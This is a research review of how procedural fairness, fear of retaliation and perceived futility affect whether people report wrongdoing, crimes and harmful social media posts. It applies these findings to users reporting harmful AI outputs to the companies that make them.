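In a survey of 204 employees at a pathology laboratory that had introduced drug testing, having a say made more difference to the perceived fairness of testing among employees who thought the penalties were severe. The effect of having a grievance procedure did not vary in the same way, so a formal right to complain may not have the same effect as being consulted.

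A fair procedure may raise ratings less among people with good results partly because their ratings are already near the top of the scale, but this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In LaTour's mock trial, winners with the court's lawyer averaged 8.83 out of 9 on one measure but only 5.25 on another, where the procedure still mattered more to the losers. Brockner and Wiesenfeld found few ratings close to the maximum in the other studies.

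They think the main reason is that people look for explanations when something bad or unexpected happens. For example, a student who fails an exam is more likely to ask how it was marked than one who passes. According to Folger's referent cognitions theory, people also become resentful when they can easily imagine getting a better result under a proper procedure. *Procedural Fairness, Outcome Favorability, and Judgments of an Authority's Responsibility* (Brockner, Fishman and colleagues, 2007) later provided support for the related idea that people use the fairness of a procedure to judge how far the authority is to blame for their result.

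The pattern extends to behaviour. Daniel Skarlicki and Folger surveyed 240 manufacturing employees about retaliation against their employer. Unfair rewards were associated with retaliation only when employees also reported unfair procedures and poor personal treatment.

Some studies found no interaction between procedure and result, and a few found the opposite of the usual pattern. The clearest exceptions involve people's opinions of themselves. In experiments by Holly Schroth and Pri Shah, a poor score damaged students' self-esteem more when the assessment was fair, probably because they could not blame the procedure. Similarly, if an AI company carefully explains why a report was mistaken, the user might respect the procedure but feel too embarrassed to report again.

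Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not combine the results statistically because the studies measured such different reactions, so their review shows that the pattern is common but does not estimate its size.

The order in which people receive information changes the pattern too. In experiments by Kees van den Bos and colleagues, students learned whether an examiner or employer had used an accurate procedure either before or after they learned their result. The procedure mattered to students with bad results in either order, but to students with good results only when they learned about it first. Someone deciding whether to make a first report has no result yet, so they can react only to what they know or assume about the procedure.

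### Judging a decision and deciding to complain

Nearly all these studies measured whether people thought a decision was fair, were satisfied with it, or still trusted the authority afterward. The experimenters also placed everyone in the dispute, so LaTour's students did not have to decide whether going to court was worth the trouble, and the workers in the money experiment did not have to find out how to contact the decision-maker.

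A few of the studies in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review measured willingness to complain, but their results don't support a simple prediction. Greenberg had 192 students do clerical work and paid them by performance or by an arbitrary rule. Students who received low pay under the arbitrary rule were especially inclined to report their treatment to an ethics board. Van den Bos and colleagues found that students were most inclined to protest when they failed a test that the examiner had graded inaccurately.

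In both cases, unfairness encouraged people to complain, but they were objecting to the procedure itself, and Greenberg's students could complain to a separate body. A user who gets a harmful answer must usually report it to the company that produced it. Distrust that leads someone to complain to a regulator or a journalist could therefore stop them from using the company's own form.

*When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) reports two laboratory studies in which people's motivation to voice a grievance depended on characteristics of the authority who would receive it.

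## Does fair treatment make people report wrongdoing at work or to the police?

Research on whistleblowing directly studies the decision to report. Whistleblowers are current or former employees who disclose wrongdoing at their organisation to someone who may be able to stop it. Internal whistleblowers tell a manager, an ethics office or a company hotline, while external ones go to the police, a regulator or the press. Companies usually prefer to hear about a problem before outsiders do, so researchers have asked whether fairer internal procedures would encourage employees to report wrongdoing.

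### The accountant and the alert line

In *The influence of organizational justice on accountant whistleblowing*, Seifert, Sweeney and colleagues (2010) ran an experiment with 447 internal auditors and management accountants. Participants considered an accountant who could report a senior executive for fraud in the company's financial statements. They judged the accountant more likely to report the fraud internally when the company's reporting procedures were fair, when managers treated people fairly, and when reports led to a fair outcome.

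The details of the scenarios affect what these results mean. Soni (2014) reports in *Perceptions of Justice as a Catalyst for Whistleblowing amongst Trainee Auditors* that Seifert and colleagues modelled the fictional company's policies on those of Procter & Gamble, which had won a British award for its whistleblower-friendly culture. Each participant read three randomly selected short scenarios about how the company had handled reporting.

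Soni adapted the scenarios for 157 trainee auditors in South Africa. In this version, a trainee called Jack finds a serious misstatement in a client's accounts, and the partner in charge tells him to leave it alone. Participants rated how likely Jack was to report the partner within the firm, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely). They did this six times, with different information about the firm each time.

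| Kind of fairness | Unfair version | Fair version | Average rating, unfair | Average rating, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | A supposedly anonymous alert line recorded a colleague's phone number. | The alert line kept the colleague anonymous. | 3.61 | 6.94 |
| Interactional | Jack's supervisor dislikes the reporting policy and gave a poor appraisal to a trainee who had used it. | The supervisor supports the policy and recommended such a trainee for an award. | 3.85 | 7.22 |
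| Distributive | The firm ignored a report that employees were charging it for personal mileage. | The firm investigated promptly and stopped the practice. | 4.55 | 6.83 |

These are large differences on a nine-point scale, but the scenarios differed in more than fairness. The recorded phone number shows Jack that the firm could identify him. The poor appraisal shows him that his supervisor has already punished someone for reporting, and the ignored mileage claims suggest that a report would achieve nothing. Participants may therefore have been responding to the danger and futility of reporting rather than to unfairness itself. The scenarios did not vary whether the firm explained its decisions, treated similar reports alike or listened to the person reporting.

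Soni's participants also predicted what Jack would do, not what they would do. Researchers ask about a third person to reduce the temptation to give a respectable answer, but people may think others are more timid or more principled than they are. Every participant also saw both versions of each scenario, so they could easily have guessed what Soni was testing.

### When procedure and outcome conflict

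The doctoral research behind the 2010 experiment tested combinations of fair and unfair procedures, treatment and outcomes. *The influence of organizational justice on the perceived likelihood of whistle-blowing* (Seifert, 2006) found that participants judged reporting most likely when all three were fair and least likely when all three were unfair. When only some were fair, participants thought reporting more likely if the outcome was fair, meaning that the company had stopped the wrongdoing. This finding is relevant to AI companies because they may follow a careful procedure and still leave a fault in place.

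Kurniawan, Utami and Pesudo (2018) set out to vary the fairness of the procedure and the outcome independently in *Organizational Justice and Whistleblowing*. They gave 80 Indonesian accounting students the role of an internal auditor who discovers fraud, and analysed the 62 who passed a check that they had understood the scenario. On a ten-point scale, willingness to report averaged 8.17 with a fair procedure and 2.94 with an unfair one. It averaged 8.73 with a fair outcome and 3.52 with an unfair one.

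If each student gave a single rating, both comparisons should produce the same average for the whole group. But weighting the results by the number of students in each condition gives about 5.5 for the procedure comparison and 6.3 for the outcome comparison. Either the students gave separate ratings for procedure and outcome, or the published figures contain an error. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that students would report under an unfair procedure if the outcome was fair, but not under a fair procedure if the outcome was unfair. They do not publish averages for the four combinations of procedure and outcome, so readers cannot check this.

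In Soni's results, by contrast, an unfair outcome discouraged reporting less than an unfair procedure or unfair treatment did. The choice of example may explain this. A firm that overlooks padded travel claims might still take misstated accounts seriously, so Jack had some reason to hope for a better response.

### Employees who had already reported

The Ethics Resource Center, an American non-profit, surveyed 612 people who had used ethics hotlines at five companies, after the companies had closed their cases (*Encouraging Employee Reporting Through Procedural Justice*, 2013). Everyone surveyed had already reported something, so the results cannot show how people who report differ from people who stay silent.

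The Center mainly measured whether employees accepted the result. It asked whether they were pleased with how the company had handled the report, and whether they would appeal or take the matter outside the company. It also asked whether they would report a similar problem again, but combined those answers with the rest.

Employees who thought the procedure was fair were more likely to accept the result. The standardised coefficient, which measures the strength of a relationship after allowing for other factors, was 0.49 for how fair the procedure seemed and 0.35 for how favourable the outcome seemed. Whether investigators had substantiated the complaint made almost no difference to acceptance once the Center allowed for these perceptions.

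The relative importance of procedure and outcome depended on what was reported. For complaints about working hours, pay and similar policies, the coefficient was 0.57 for procedure and 0.16 for outcome. For violence, harassment and discrimination, outcome mattered slightly more, with a coefficient of 0.47 compared with 0.43 for procedure. Someone who reports a chatbot for encouraging self-harm may similarly care more about whether the company stops it than about how politely the company replies.

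Procedural justice predicted acceptance, with a coefficient of 0.51, even among the roughly 45% of employees who knew nothing about the outcome of their report. This is encouraging for companies that cannot disclose what they did, as often happens in personnel matters. But unlike a user who clicks a button and hears nothing, these employees could judge whether an investigator was neutral and cared about their concerns.

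Having a say had no separate relationship with perceived fairness once the Center controlled for courtesy, trust and the quality of the decision. Voice may still matter indirectly, since employees may have trusted the investigators partly for listening to them. But the result suggests that a chance to speak adds little if people think the decision was careless.

The sample was also unrepresentative. Only 13% of the callers who had expressed interest completed the survey, and the Center suspected that dissatisfied people were more likely to respond. About two-thirds of respondents were unwilling to accept the outcome, but only 39% of these planned to pursue the matter further inside the company, and 31% would consider going outside it. The Center acknowledges that some of the others may have given up, so a company that counted only appeals could wrongly conclude that they were satisfied.

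### Intending to report and reporting

Experiments on whistleblowing usually measure intentions because real whistleblowers are hard to find. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) is a meta-analysis that combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. It found that characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to the intention to report than to actual reporting. Experiments that measure intentions may therefore exaggerate how much a change in procedure would affect the number of reports.

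Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, compared intentions and actions in a survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Employees who had suspected serious economic crime at their company said whether they had reported it, and the rest said how likely they would be to report it. A little over 40% of those who had suspected a crime had reported it. On the same five-point scale, employees who had suspected a crime averaged 2.70, compared with 3.35 for the rest.

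Oelrich found that mostly the same factors predicted intentions and actions, but fear of retaliation had a stronger effect on real decisions. Each extra point of fear was associated with a drop of 0.32 points in actual reporting and 0.08 points in intended reporting. This seems to conflict with the meta-analysis, though the scale may explain part of the gap. Oelrich scored real decisions as either 1 or 5, while people imagining the situation could choose anything from 1 to 5, so the same effect could look larger in real cases. In a separate analysis of only the people who said they were very likely or very unlikely to report in the imagined situation, fear had a similar effect on intentions and actions.

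The survey also cannot show how many people say they would report wrongdoing but then don't, because different employees answered the questions about real and hypothetical wrongdoing. To measure this, researchers would have to ask people about their intentions, then track whether those who later encountered wrongdoing reported it.

Oelrich asked about compliance measures such as training, a code of conduct and a compliance officer, but did not measure procedural justice. Employees at companies with more of these measures were more likely to have reported their suspicions. They were no less afraid of retaliation, so the measures may have worked by making clear what employees should report and to whom.

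### Fear of retaliation and the belief that nothing will change

Employees have good reason to fear retaliation. *Predicting Whistleblowing Intention* (Odri, Volarov and colleagues, 2025) cites research on American companies that had committed financial fraud, in which 82% of whistleblowers who gave their names said they had suffered retaliation. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025), a review, notes that research often associates the period after people report with significant harm.

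Confidentiality can make people more willing to report wrongdoing. In *Whistleblowing in public accounting*, a survey of 122 auditors, participants were less likely to report if the firm would disclose their identity. A promise to protect their identity worked about as well as full anonymity. But formal promises can backfire. Malimage and Pinello (2025), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, describe an experiment by Wainberg and Perreault in which strict policies against retaliation made employees think more about the danger of retaliation and become less willing to report.

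Fear may also change where people report. Odri and colleagues surveyed 220 employees in Serbia and found that those who feared retaliation more were less willing to report wrongdoing inside their organisation, but slightly more willing to go to outside authorities or the media. The intention to report could instead cause the fear, since someone who plans to contact the police has more reason to expect retaliation. Still, a company that receives few internal reports cannot assume that its employees have few complaints.

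The evidence is less consistent on whether people are less willing to report when they think reporting is futile. Auditors in the public accounting survey were more willing to report when they trusted their firm to investigate and act. But when Malimage and Pinello surveyed 269 MBA students, most of whom had jobs, the belief that reporting would work did not predict willingness to report. The personal harm students expected from reporting and their confidence that they could report effectively did predict it. The survey measured the belief that reporting works with only two questions, after a third was dropped because it did not fit with the others, so this result is weak evidence that the belief is unimportant.

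*Predictors of responses to organizational wrongdoing* (Casal and Bogui, 2008) separated management accountants' intention to report and stay from their intention to report and leave. Both intentions were stronger when they expected reporting to work and thought it was their responsibility. Expected retaliation reduced the intention to report and stay, but was not among the factors that predicted reporting and leaving. Like AI users, people who are about to leave have less to lose. If the comparison holds, users' decisions would depend less on fear and more on whether they expect the company to do anything.

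Fear of reporting can be hard to separate from the belief that reporting is futile. Oelrich's measure of fear included doubts about whether the company would investigate thoroughly, and employees with such doubts also tended to worry about confidentiality and consequences at work. Employees may also expect an employer that ignores complaints to punish the people who make them.

Both explanations also overlap with procedural justice, because a fair procedure should protect the people who use it and ensure that their reports are taken seriously. In a better test, researchers would tell every participant that reporting is safe and that the company acts on valid reports, then vary whether the company treats cases consistently, explains its decisions and lets people comment. None of the whistleblowing experiments described here did this, so they provide clearer evidence for the effects of protection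 and visible action than for those of consistency, transparency or voice.

### Reporting crime to the police

Victims and witnesses of crime are in some ways more like AI users than employees are, because they do not work for the organisation that receives their report and usually deal with it only occasionally. The factors that predict reporting at work may predict reporting less well in such settings. The factors that Odri and colleagues measured, together with age, gender and education, explained 28% of the variation in willingness to report internally, but only 7% of the variation in willingness to report to outsiders such as the police.

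Jason Sunshine and Tom Tyler surveyed New York residents for *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support for Policing* (2003). Residents who thought the police used fair procedures were more likely to see them as a legitimate authority, and those who saw them as legitimate were more willing to help them, for example by reporting crimes. Legitimacy was more strongly linked to perceived fairness than to the police's success in fighting crime. But a survey at one point in time cannot show that fair treatment made people more willing to help, because people who already support the police may judge their conduct more kindly.

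In *Victim Willingness to Report Crime to Police* (2014), Kristina Murphy and Julie Barkworth found that fair treatment mattered more to some kinds of Australian crime victims, while practical outcomes mattered more to others. The hotline survey similarly found that outcomes became more important when employees reported violence or harassment, so there may be no general answer to whether fair treatment or outcomes matter more.

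These surveys measured what people said they would do. In *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (2016), Matthew Desmond, Andrew Papachristos and David Kirk instead analysed emergency calls in Milwaukee. They found that residents, especially in Black neighbourhoods, reported fewer crimes after a newspaper revealed that police officers had beaten Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man. Michael Zoorob argued in 2020 that the finding depended on an outlier in the data. If the original finding is right, people can stop reporting because of how an authority treated someone else. But the beating may have made residents fear the police as well as see them as unfair, so this study can't isolate the effect of procedural justice either.

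### How an AI user's position compares

| Condition | Employee reporting internally | Person reporting a crime | AI user reporting an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Depends on the organisation for a job | Does not work for the police | Usually does not work for the company |
| Retaliation | Risks dismissal, poor appraisals or hostility from colleagues | Mainly risks revenge by the offender | Usually risks little, but may worry about losing an account |
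| Wrongdoer | Usually a colleague or manager | A person, though perhaps an unknown one | A system, often with no individual to blame |
| Continuing relationship | Deals with the organisation every day | Usually has only occasional contact | Ranges from a single visit to daily use |

Most AI users don't risk their jobs by reporting, so making reporting safer would probably encourage them less than it encourages employees. But someone who received a harmful answer while breaking the AI company's rules might fear a ban, and someone using a work account might not want their employer to see the conversation. These users could respond to confidentiality much as the auditors did.

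When there is no identifiable wrongdoer, it is harder to see whether a report had any effect. An employee may notice that a dishonest manager has left, and a crime victim may learn of an arrest. AI users can rarely connect a change in the model to their own report, so even those who expect effective action may never find out whether it happened.

Like employees, people who use a chatbot every day have a continuing relationship with a company and repeated chances to learn how it responds to problems. But they can usually switch to a competitor more easily than an employee can change jobs, so a dissatisfied user may leave without the company ever learning why.

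## Does fair treatment make people report harmful posts on social media?

Social media users resemble AI users more than employees or crime victims do, because they usually report to a company through a short form. Researchers have asked them how fair flagging seems and whether they would do it, but the results conflict. In two Chinese surveys, people who thought the procedure was fair or transparent were much more willing to report harmful comments. In a large American experiment, some changes to a flagging form made it seem more transparent or gave people more of a say, but none made them significantly more willing to flag again.

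### What a flag can express

Companies learned very little from early flagging tools about what users objected to. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, compared several platforms' tools. On the short-video service Vine, users could only press a button to report a post, without giving a reason. YouTube had menus, submenus and a text box for up to 500 characters. Even there, Crawford and Gillespie thought flags offered only a "narrow vocabulary of complaint". Users could not easily express how serious a problem was, and could not dispute the rules or explain that a post was troubling but worth keeping.

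Most of these platforms also told users little or nothing about the decision. Facebook, the main exception, let users track each of their flags on a "support dashboard" and cancel a flag before anyone reviewed it. When Crawford and Gillespie tried it informally, Facebook replied within 24 hours and briefly explained why it had or had not acted. Crawford and Gillespie saw the dashboard as a tactical response to critics who had called Facebook unresponsive.

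### An experiment with 54 flagging forms

Shim and Jhaver (2024; journal version 2026) tested whether the design of a flagging form affects how fair it seems, in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*. In May 2024 they recruited American adults through a survey company, and analysed the answers of 2,936. Each participant read seven posts that broke typical platform rules and chose one to flag. The most common choices were an offer to sell a sexual video of a woman (30%), a claim that drinking bleach prevents Covid-19 (24%) and a call for Mexicans to be beaten and jailed (21%).

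Participants then filled in one of 54 versions of the form, which Shim and Jhaver assigned at random. The versions covered every combination of four components:

- Categories: no menu, a menu of nine kinds of violation, or the same menu followed by a more detailed one.
- Guidelines: none, a short list of banned content, or the list with example posts.
- Text box: none, or a box inviting participants to describe the problem.
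- Reviewer: a thank-you message alone, or the same message with a note that either human moderators or an automated moderator would review the flag.

After submitting the flag, participants rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Criterion | What participants rated |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the mechanism "will review each flagged post consistently", regardless of the flagger's gender, age, account history or other personal characteristics |
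| Transparency | Whether it offers "sufficient visibility into the important elements of the flag review process" |
| Voice | Whether it "allows me to fully express my objections with the flagged post" |

They also rated how demanding the form was and how likely they were to use it to report inappropriate posts on a platform they use.

The text box had the largest effect, raising average voice ratings from 4.94 to 5.67. That is not very surprising, because people were rating whether they could express their objections, and the box gave them a place to do so. They were not rating whether they thought anyone would read or consider what they wrote. Shim and Jhaver also did not ask for an overall judgement of fairness, so they did not test the voice effect.

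A menu of categories also raised the voice rating, by about 0.35 points, but only when there was no text box. The more detailed menu was no better than the simple one. Because the menus helped in those versions, Shim and Jhaver advise platforms that lack the resources to read written comments to offer at least a good menu.

Showing participants guidelines raised the average transparency rating from 5.15 to 5.33, or to 5.44 if the guidelines included examples. Participants who saw the guidelines learned which posts the platform bans, but not who would review their flag or how long the review would take.

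No component reliably changed the consistency rating, which averaged between 5.48 and 5.61 however Shim and Jhaver grouped the forms. They report that the simple menu got significantly higher consistency ratings than the detailed one (p = 0.01), the opposite of what they had predicted. However, their test statistic of 1.91 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06 on the usual two-sided test, and the overall comparison of the three menu conditions was not significant.

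Participants had little evidence on which to rate consistency, because they had flagged one post on an imaginary platform and had not seen how it treated anyone else's flag. Their ratings of about 5.5 suggest that they gave the platform the benefit of the doubt.

Telling participants whether the reviewer was human or automated made no significant difference to any of the three ratings. Shim and Jhaver had expected an automated reviewer to seem more consistent and a human one to give people more voice. Participants' preferences may have partly cancelled out, since 61 asked for human reviewers in their written comments and 24 asked for automated ones.

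### How large the gains were

Dividing a difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary, gives a standardised effect that researchers can compare across questions. The pooled standard deviation combines the variation in both groups. For voice, 1,444 participants had a text box and 1,492 did not, and their standard deviations were 1.35 and 1.64:

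√[(1,443 × 1.35² + 1,491 × 1.64²) ÷ 2,934] = 1.50

The difference of 0.73 points divided by 1.50 gives a standardised effect of 0.49. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference | Pooled standard deviation | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, with and without a text box | 5.67 and 4.94 | 0.73 | 1.50 | 0.49 |
| Transparency, guidelines with examples and no guidelines | 5.44 and 5.15 | 0.29 | 1.37 | 0.21 |
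| Transparency, short guidelines and no guidelines | 5.33 and 5.15 | 0.18 | 1.41 | 0.13 |
| Effort, with and without a text box | 3.86 and 3.66 | 0.20 | 1.77 | 0.11 |

By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. So the text box had a medium effect on voice, and the guidelines had a small effect on transparency.

Neither gain came with a significant increase in people's stated likelihood of using the form again. For the text box, Shim and Jhaver give a test statistic of 1.07 instead of the two averages. Multiplying that statistic by √(1/1,444 + 1/1,492), or 0.037, gives a standardised effect of 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.11. The text box may therefore have made people slightly more willing to flag, but a large increase is unlikely. The guidelines made almost no difference (p = 0.98), and the menus and the information about reviewers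 had no significant effect.

The effort of writing may have cancelled out some of the benefit of being heard. Participants found the form a little more demanding with a text box, and Shim and Jhaver suggest making the box optional. The ratings may understate this effort, because Shim and Jhaver excluded 496 people who dropped out during the survey. If longer forms made some of them quit, the people who minded the effort most are missing from the results.

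Every participant who stayed in the experiment had to flag a post, so it could not show whether a better form persuades someone who is undecided about flagging. *Bystanders and Reporters* (Quint et al., 2026), a study of people who report illegal content in Germany, cites the experiment to support the claim that users intervene more when they believe enforcement is transparent and fair, but Shim and Jhaver did not find this.

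### What participants asked for

Shim and Jhaver also asked participants how they would make flagging more consistent, more transparent and more expressive. They sorted the suggestions into five themes:

| Theme | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Outcome notices and faster review | 29% |
| Information about the review procedure, including progress updates and statistics | 24% |
| More ways to express an objection | 24% |
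| Preventing false flags and protecting people who flag | 12% |
| Who the reviewers should be | 11% |

The most common request, from 284 people, was to hear the outcome and the reasons for it. Another 137 wanted to track their flag through the review, and one of them suggested using an incident number. Only 12 asked for a right to appeal. Facebook's dashboard had offered outcome notices and tracking a decade earlier, so these requests were not technically difficult to meet.

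None of the 54 forms included an outcome notice or a way to track the flag. Shim and Jhaver left outcomes out to study the procedure on its own, so they varied what people see while submitting a flag, although many participants cared more about what happens afterwards. Still, people who are asked for improvements tend to name what is missing. The participants' requests show that they would like a notice, but don't show that they would flag more posts if they got one.

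### Two surveys of Chinese users

In *Antecedents of Reporting Harmful Comments*, Xie, Song and Bai (2025) surveyed 3,000 internet users in China in March 2021 about reporting other people's comments. Most earlier research on transparency in content moderation, they say, concerned people whose own posts a platform had removed. Participants in the 2021 survey saw five harmful comments, including a threat to have someone stabbed and a false cure for Covid-19, and rated how strongly they agreed that they would report such a comment, email the platform about it or submit a complaint.

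Willingness to report correlated slightly more strongly with perceived transparency (0.545) than with how much people thought the comments influenced themselves and others (0.517). Participants who rated transparency one point higher were about 0.38 points more willing to report, after adjusting for their other attitudes, age, gender, education and social media use.

Transparency also seemed to strengthen the link between holding the platform responsible and being willing to report. Each extra point of responsibility people assigned to the platform went with 0.28 points more willingness among those who found the procedure transparent, but only 0.11 among those who found it opaque. Perhaps people who want a platform to act will report a comment only if they have some idea how to get it to act.

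The transparency questions measured how much participants felt they knew about moderation more than how much the platform disclosed. Participants rated whether they knew how to report a comment, how the platform deals with reports, which words it bans, which content is easier to report successfully, and why it deletes their own comments. Someone could learn much of this from experience, even if the platform published nothing. People who don't know how to report a comment are also unlikely to say they would report one, so some of the correlation between transparency and willingness to report comes from the questions themselves.

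Someone who misuses the reporting system could also get a high score. Xie and colleagues cite research on Chinese fan groups that report rivals' posts to silence them. Members of these groups would have good reason to learn which content is easiest to get removed. Greater willingness to report therefore does not always mean more reports of real harm.

Zhu and Song (2025), in *Users’ perception of media content and content moderation*, surveyed 500 users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, in March 2022. They used the same questions about transparency and nearly the same questions about willingness to report, and added questions about perceived fairness. Willingness correlated with transparency at 0.601 and with fairness at 0.574. Both still predicted willingness after Zhu and Song adjusted for how often people had reported comments before and how harmful they thought such comments were to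 others. Each extra point of transparency was associated with 0.27 points more willingness, and each extra point of fairness with 0.21.

Zhu and Song also measured perceived human agency, the belief that people make the rules for reports, enforce them and control the system. It had a modest correlation with willingness to report (0.283), but no direct relationship once they allowed for fairness and transparency (−0.005 points). They suggest that human involvement may matter because it makes the procedure seem fairer and clearer. People who saw little human control were much more willing to report comments they thought damaging to others than other comments. This difference was smaller among people who saw a lot of human control.

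Only one of the four fairness questions was about how Weibo handles reports. Two were about whether the results were appropriate or reasonable, and the last was about overall satisfaction. The scale therefore measures something closer to distributive justice than to procedural justice. The findings show that people who like Weibo's decisions are more willing to report comments, but they don't show that a fair procedure encourages reporting. Neither Chinese survey measured voice or consistency between users.

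### Why the surveys and the experiment disagree

Shim and Jhaver assigned the forms at random, so the groups should have differed only in the form they saw. In the surveys, people who found the procedure transparent may have differed in other ways, such as being more experienced, more trusting or more committed to cleaning up the platform. Reporting could also make the procedure seem more transparent, because people who report many comments learn how the system works. Weibo users who had reported more often did see the procedure as more transparent (a correlation of 0.387). Zhu and Song allowed for this, but Xie and colleagues did not, and they warn that their correlations do not establish causes.

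The survey method can also inflate correlations. Participants rated both the procedure and their willingness to report in one sitting, mostly by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a seven-point scale. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which produces a correlation even between unrelated questions.

Zhu and Song found a correlation of 0.783 between Weibo users' ratings of fairness and transparency, so the two shared about 61% of their variation. Users' general opinion of the platform may have affected all their answers. If so, a company could not assume that publishing its procedures would have the same effect as being well liked, and the separate figures for fairness and transparency would be weak evidence of which one matters more.

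Participants were also judging different things. Weibo users had often dealt with the platform for years and could draw on past decisions, news stories and friends' complaints, while the Americans saw one form on an unnamed platform for a few minutes. A box or a list of rules is unlikely to change anyone's mind about whether a company acts on flags, and Shim and Jhaver never told participants what happened to their flags. The national settings also differ, since the Chinese government requires platforms to provide a way to report content.

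However, the results for transparency conflict less than they seem to. If the whole relationship that Xie and colleagues found is causal, an increase of one standard deviation in transparency would raise willingness by about 0.34 standard deviations. The guidelines with examples raised transparency by 0.21, so they would have raised willingness by 0.21 × 0.34, or about 0.07. That is less than the experiment's margin of error for that comparison, which was about 0.09. Shim and Jhaver could easily have missed such a small effect, even with nearly 3,000 participants, because the guidelines only slightly changed how transparent the form seemed.

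By the same reasoning, if voice were as strongly related to willingness as transparency was in China, the text box should have increased willingness by 0.49 × 0.34, or about 0.17. That is above the top of the experiment's confidence interval, 0.11. So either being able to explain an objection matters less to people's willingness than knowing how the system works, or the effort of writing cancelled out the benefit.

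Some evidence suggests that information can encourage flagging. Xie and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Teresa Naab and others, which found that people were more likely to flag uncivil comments when they had plenty of information about what the flag button was for. Shim and Jhaver cite another study in which users who looked at a site's guidelines were more likely to flag harassment, although people who bother to read guidelines may be more likely to flag anyway. In both cases the information helped people decide whether and how to flag, but did not tell them how fairly the platform would review the flag.

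### Why people flag, and what puts them off

Interviews can reveal motives that a short questionnaire misses. For *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), Zhang, Montague and Jhaver interviewed 25 people who had flagged something on social media within the past month. They deliberately favoured members of marginalised groups, who are more likely to face abuse online. The sample is therefore weak evidence of how common each view is, and it leaves out people who have never flagged a post.

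Most of the interviewees' reasons for flagging had little to do with the procedure. They flagged posts they thought were wrong, often to protect children, relatives or strangers. More than half thought every user has a duty to flag violations, and one compared flagging to picking up plastic bottles in the street. When friends asked them to flag a post, most looked at it and decided for themselves, but one said he might flag it without checking.

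Few of them consulted a platform's guidelines. They usually decided that a post was harmful and then looked for the category that fitted best. This may help explain why guidelines had no effect on willingness to report in the American experiment.

The German study found similar motives in a larger group. Quint and colleagues surveyed 699 people who had reported potentially illegal content to REspect!, an independent organisation that passes such reports to platforms and the police. Asked why they report content in general, 35% chose civic duty and 19% chose advocacy for a cause, while relatively few chose personal experience of hate speech. The content they reported was also more likely to target a group they did not belong to (39%) than to attack them personally (18%). People who act from duty may keep reporting even when they think the procedure is poor, which would weaken the link between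 fairness and reporting.

The interviewees' main complaint was that platforms ignored them. Some never received a reply. Platforms told others they would act, but the post was still there a week or more later. Several said these experiences made them less likely to flag posts in future. One had become selective because so many earlier flags had achieved nothing. Another saw a post accusing a sexual assault victim of lying and did not flag it because she expected Twitter to treat it as a matter of opinion.

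The interviewees who felt ignored had often heard nothing from the platform and seen the post stay up. A company could fix either problem alone, by explaining honestly why it is leaving a post up or by removing the post without telling anyone. Because these interviewees had often experienced both problems, their accounts cannot show whether a good explanation would have kept them flagging posts after a refusal.

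Users who heard nothing back also had to guess what had happened to their reports. When a post vanished from their own feeds, three interviewees assumed that the platform had removed it. Another suspected that Twitter only blocks the reported account for the person who flagged it, and complained that she had no way of finding out. Like the participants in the American experiment, the interviewees wanted updates at each stage, which Zhang and colleagues compare to tracking a package.

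Effort and fear also discouraged people from reporting. Some could not find a category that matched the problem, and those who saw the most abuse had to go through the form repeatedly. Although platforms do not tell the author who flagged a post, one woman received insulting private messages from someone after she spoke out against their post and then flagged it. Others worried that the platform's staff might see their personal details.

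A few interviewees kept flagging posts without much hope. One professor thought that flagging might only make her feel better, but she still valued the chance that it would protect others from dangerous information. Another suspected that companies provide flags mainly to make users feel they have a say.

### When people stop trusting the platform

Someone who loses trust in a platform may complain elsewhere instead of giving up. Quint and colleagues asked people why they had used REspect! when the platform had its own reporting tool. The main reason was frustration that platforms, especially Facebook and X, left up content that seemed illegal. Many also trusted REspect! to be thorough and fair. Similarly, underpaid students in Greenberg's laboratory study took their complaints to a separate ethics board.

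Most of these people had used REspect! only once, but many had reported content to platforms or other websites ten or more times. Distrust and frequent reporting can therefore go together, at least among people with strong convictions. The respondents were unusually politically active and well to the left of the German public; 84% had signed a petition in the previous year, and half had attended a protest. The survey could not include anyone who had become discouraged and stopped reporting.

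Quint and colleagues cite a German survey in which 34% of people had reported content to a platform, but only about 5% had reported it to an outside organisation. If users stop trusting a platform, many posts they would have reported to it may therefore go unreported.

None of these studies tracked whether a reply changed what people flagged next. Shim and Jhaver's participants never received a reply, the Chinese surveys measured what people said they were willing to do, and Zhang and colleagues asked people to recall how they had reacted. Platforms have records of who flagged a post, what reply they received and whether they flagged another, but Quint and colleagues note that companies do not systematically disclose data on reporting behaviour.

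## How does reporting an AI output differ from reporting a person's post?

When someone reports a chatbot's answer, the company judges its own product, whereas a platform reviewing a flagged post judges what another user wrote. The AI company has more to lose than the platform by agreeing with the report, and the person who sent it has fewer ways to find out what happened. These differences limit how far the research on flagging applies to AI companies.

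| | Flagging a post | Reporting an answer in a private chat |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Another user | The company's model, responding to the reporting user |
| Audience | Anyone who can see the post | Usually only the reporting user, though others may get similar answers |
| Main remedy | Remove the post or restrict its author | Change the model, its instructions or its filters |
| What the user can check | Whether the post is still there | Whether the model repeats the answer, which proves little |
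| What the report reveals | Mainly the user's opinion of the post | The user's own side of the conversation |

The two procedures overlap when someone publishes an AI image on a social network. The network can take the image down, but only the company behind the image generator can stop it from producing more.

### The company as judge in its own case

Under Leventhal's rule of bias suppression, decision-makers should have no stake in the result. Both platforms and AI companies can break this rule. A platform, for example, may earn advertising money from a popular account that spreads harmful posts. But a platform can remove a post and blame its author, whereas an AI company that upholds a report has to accept that its own product caused the problem and bear the cost.

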